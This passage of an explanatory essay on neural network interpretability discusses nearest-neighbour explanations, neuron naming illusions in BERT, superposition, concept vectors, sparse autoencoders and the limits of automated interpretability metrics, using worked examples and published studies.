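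Wallace and colleagues concede that their method misses some important words. If a review praises a film in four different ways, removing any one of them hardly changes the neighbours, so none of the four gets a high score. Calibrating the conformity scores, as the original DkNN does, didn't improve the explanations.

They also report that the neighbours were useless as explanations. For film reviews and SNLI, people couldn't see why the nearest training texts were relevant. In the Obama example, by contrast, people learned something from the pictures, and the labels added nothing.

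### Two codes with the same neighbours

Neighbours that all have the right label don't show what single neurons detect. Suppose two networks each have four neurons in their last hidden layer and represent the four classes as follows:

| Class | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Dog | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Car | 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Truck | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 |

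The first network has one label detector per class, and the second has none. In the second network, the first neuron is always on, the second detects "small", the third detects "furry", and the fourth is active for cats and trucks.

In both networks, any two classes differ in exactly two neurons, so the distance between them is always √2. Rotating the first code and then adding ½ to every activation gives the second. For example, the rotation takes "dog" from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (½, −½, ½, −½), and adding ½ gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Neither step changes any distance, so if the individual pictures scattered around these points undergo the same two steps, every picture keeps the same Euclidean neighbours in the same order.

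The DkNN uses the cosine. A rotation doesn't change the cosine either, but adding ½ does. The cosine between two different classes is 0 in the first network. In the second, it is 0.71 between cats and any other class and 0.5 between any two of the others. Pictures of the same class still have a cosine of 1 if they lie at the same point, so they are the nearest neighbours in both networks. If each class has at least k training pictures, all k neighbours have the right label in both networks, and the DkNN reports the same credibility.

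The output layer can also compute the same scores from both codes. In the second network, half the sum of the four activations minus 1 gives 1 for a cat and 0 for everything else, like the first network's cat neuron. Tests of single neurons would easily distinguish the networks, because switching off the first network's cat neuron affects only cats, while switching off the second's "furry" neuron affects both cats and dogs.

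The same applies to AlexNet's fifth layer. After Bau and colleagues rotated its activations, far fewer concepts had their own detector, but a DkNN that searched this layer would have found the same neighbours as before.

### What a shared label leaves out

A label also doesn't show which feature made two inputs similar. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a finding by Brendel and Bethge that image models can recognise a fish by the fingers of the person holding it. The nearest neighbours of such a picture might all show the same kind of fish, also held by anglers. Their labels would then be correct and the credibility high, even though the network had responded to the fingers. Someone could notice this only by looking at the pictures themselves.

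Even the pictures may not show why the neighbours are close to the input. The basketball players shared a ball in the air with the photograph of Obama, but they often also shared white clothes and the position of their arms. Different neighbours may also be close for different reasons. Half of the fish might resemble the input in their scales and the other half in the fingers around them, but the DkNN would count them all as equal support for one label.

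Separating these reasons requires changing the input. Wallace and colleagues' method could be applied to pictures by covering the fingers and counting how many neighbours still have the same label. As with the film reviews, this could miss a feature if another feature is enough to keep the neighbours the same.

### Naming neurons after their strongest examples

Naming a single neuron after the inputs that activate it most raises a similar problem. The measurements of class selectivity showed that such a neuron can miss most members of the class it seems to detect. The name can also depend on which dataset researchers use.

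Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, demonstrated this with BERT, a language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number in the final layer as a neuron and looked up the sentences that activated it most in four collections of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". Those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

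To find out how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. They also examined the top sentences for random directions, which mix all 768 neurons:

| Ten sentences from | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top of a single neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
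| The top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| A random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were real in that random sentences rarely had them. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, and neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. A clear pattern is therefore not evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that BERT places similar sentences close together. The top sentences in any direction therefore tend to come from the same neighbourhood and have something in common, even if the direction itself doesn't represent what they share. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's representations, so the pattern changes from one collection to the next.

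This result seems to conflict with the AlexNet rotation experiment, in which single filters matched far more concepts than random mixtures of filters did. One possible reason is that AlexNet sets each filter's negative activations to zero separately, whereas BERT's final layer has no such step. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, mention such steps as an explanation for why any single neurons are interpretable. The two studies also measured different things, because Bau and colleagues compared filters with a fixed list of concepts, while the readers of BERT's sentences could accept any pattern they noticed.

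Generated images don't depend on a collection, but they can mislead in other ways. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random noise. The image calculated to activate it most could be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noisy pictures the neuron responds to. The paper also warns against assuming that each neuron is responsible for a clearly separate part of the task, or that its behaviour is typical of the whole network.

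### Neurons with several meanings

Even an accurate description of the examples that activate a polysemantic neuron most strongly covers only some of what the neuron does. *NeuroInspect* (2023) uses class labels to look for the rest. For a neuron in the layer just before the output, it selects the classes whose scores depend most on that neuron and generates a separate image for each. One neuron in a ResNet-18 responded to long diagonal lines, groups of round holes and animal faces. Labels are useful here because they separate the neuron's uses, though none of the three descriptions is itself a label.

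Olah and colleagues traced how superposition in InceptionV1 produces neurons that respond to unrelated features. One layer contains a car detector, but the next has none because the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They argue that a later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Suppose neuron a is active for dogs facing left, neuron b for dogs facing right, and both for cars. The next layer can recover all three features, if it sets negative results to zero:

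left-facing dog = a − b

right-facing dog = b − a

car = a + b − 1

A car activates both neurons, so the third formula gives 1 and the other two give 0. A left-facing dog activates only a, so only the first formula gives 1. The code fails for a picture of two dogs facing each other, which also activates both neurons and so can't be distinguished from a car. If such pictures are rare, the network gains a third feature with few errors.

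Someone who named neuron a after its strongest examples might call it a dog detector, a car detector or something vaguer, depending on the pictures. A nearest-neighbour search on the same layer would still separate cars from dogs, because cars lie at (1, 1) and each kind of dog lies at its own point. Superposition can therefore make single neurons hard to name even when an input's nearest neighbours all share a label.

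### Looking for directions instead

If features are spread over many neurons, researchers can look for them as directions in a layer's representation space. In one approach, a researcher chooses a concept, collects examples with and without it, trains a linear probe to separate the two groups, and uses the probe's weights as a concept vector. The further an input's representation lies in the vector's direction, the more of the concept the input has.

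Concept vectors can find features that no single neuron detects, but they don't show that the network itself computes those features. In the network with one neuron per class, the direction (1, 1, −1, −1) separates furry things from vehicles perfectly, even though the network only has label detectors. The "furry" vector adds the cat and dog neurons and subtracts the vehicle neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists similar limitations of probes, which need carefully chosen data and detect correlations rather than causes.

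A direction that appears to represent a concept in one kind of text may also have little to do with it in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation in BERT rose. In any one collection of text, 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words showed such a trend, but only 7.4% showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

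Researchers can test a direction by changing a representation along it and observing the output, but this test can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, shows that a change along an arbitrary direction can affect the output through parts of the network that play no role in normal operation. Suppose neuron u is active for furry things but has no influence on the output, while neuron v strongly promotes "cat" but is always zero in normal operation. The activations of u and v are then (0, 0) for a car and (1, 0) for a cat. The direction halfway between the two neurons' axes distinguishes them, because the cat lies further along it. If we give the car the cat's position along this direction, the car moves to (½, ½). Neuron v is now active, which raises the score for "cat".

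*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the word "illusion", arguing that such effects are facts about how networks work and that a good method should be able to discover them. The disagreement is partly about what the explanation is for. Knowing that changing the direction changes the network's answer may be enough for researchers who want to control the network, but the direction in the example is the wrong explanation of how it normally recognises cats.

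A second approach is to search for directions without choosing concepts first. Klindt and colleagues did this in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each direction by the average similarity of the five images that activated it most, as measured by another network. This score agreed moderately well with people's judgements, though only in early layers. Directions found by clustering the representations scored higher than single neurons. The advantage was largest when the researchers measured similarity by colour and smallest when they measured it by class label.

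The clusters may have an unfair advantage in this comparison. The method groups images with similar representations, so a cluster's top images are likely to be close neighbours and therefore to look alike, as BERT's top sentences did. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between clusters and neurons in untrained networks, so learned features cannot explain the whole gap.

### Sparse autoencoders

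Sparse autoencoders also search for directions without being given concepts, and they have become the most popular method for undoing superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce the representations in one layer of a larger network. For a representation h, it computes

z = sparse(E h + b)

reconstruction = D z

The list z has many more entries than h, but training keeps most entries of z at zero for any given input. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature, so that a layer with 1,000 neurons could reveal 10,000 features.

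*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025) reports several problems with this method. One is that the reconstruction loses information that the network uses. When researchers replaced representations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Larger autoencoders lose less information, but in the extreme case they could assign a separate latent to every example, which would explain nothing.

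The size of the autoencoder also affects what its latents represent. A small autoencoder may have one latent for cats, while a larger one may have separate latents for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. "Siamese cat" and "Persian cat" are labels in ImageNet, so in an ImageNet classifier the autoencoder's size could determine whether its latents look like features or labels. Latents can also have odd gaps. One might be active for words beginning with "e" except "elephant", because a separate latent is active for "elephant" instead.

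Some concepts have no latent. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked one for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chats had one. But *Open Problems* also describes a latent that was more accurate than the official labels of a language dataset. The method can evidently find useful directions, but researchers can't assume its latents are the network's own basic units.

An autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of latents, so researchers rely on automatic scores to judge how interpretable the latents are. In a typical test, a language model reads an automatically generated description of a latent, along with examples in which certain words are marked, and judges whether the marked words activate the latent.

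Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on what a network has learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A random copy can't have learned any features of language, yet in many settings its latents scored about as well as those of the trained model. The scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that gave a word a new random representation each time it appeared.

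A random network can score well because the same word always enters it as the same list of numbers. A latent that is active only on the word "cat" gets a high score because it is easy to describe, but detecting a word the network has just received requires no learned computation. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different words activated each latent. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of words in deeper layers, while in the random copies they mostly continued to respond to only one or a few.

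This second measure shows that the autoencoders did find something different in trained models. Heap and colleagues argue only that a high average score isn't enough to show that the latents matter to the model's computation, and they explicitly don't claim that the latents of trained models are meaningless. The scores also differed more between trained and random networks when the models were small. Comparing a trained network with a random copy is therefore a useful check for any such method, as it was for the linear probes that could read digits from an untrained classifier.

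### Combining several tests

Each of these methods can go wrong on its own, so Olah and colleagues tested InceptionV1's curve detectors in seven ways. They generated images that activate the neurons as strongly as possible, and looked at photographs that activate them strongly and moderately. They drew artificial curves, and rotated photographs to check that as one neuron's activation faded, the activation of the next neuron in the family rose. They also examined the weights that build the detectors from simpler lines and curves, and found that later neurons use the detectors' output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set a curve detector's weights by hand and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

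None of these tests uses the network's class labels. Together they provide strong evidence that the neurons detect curves, though Olah and colleagues say the neurons might still respond to something else in rare cases or more weakly. Such tests are harder for complex features. Researchers can easily draw artificial curves, but they need a three-dimensional model of a dog to vary the angle of its head.
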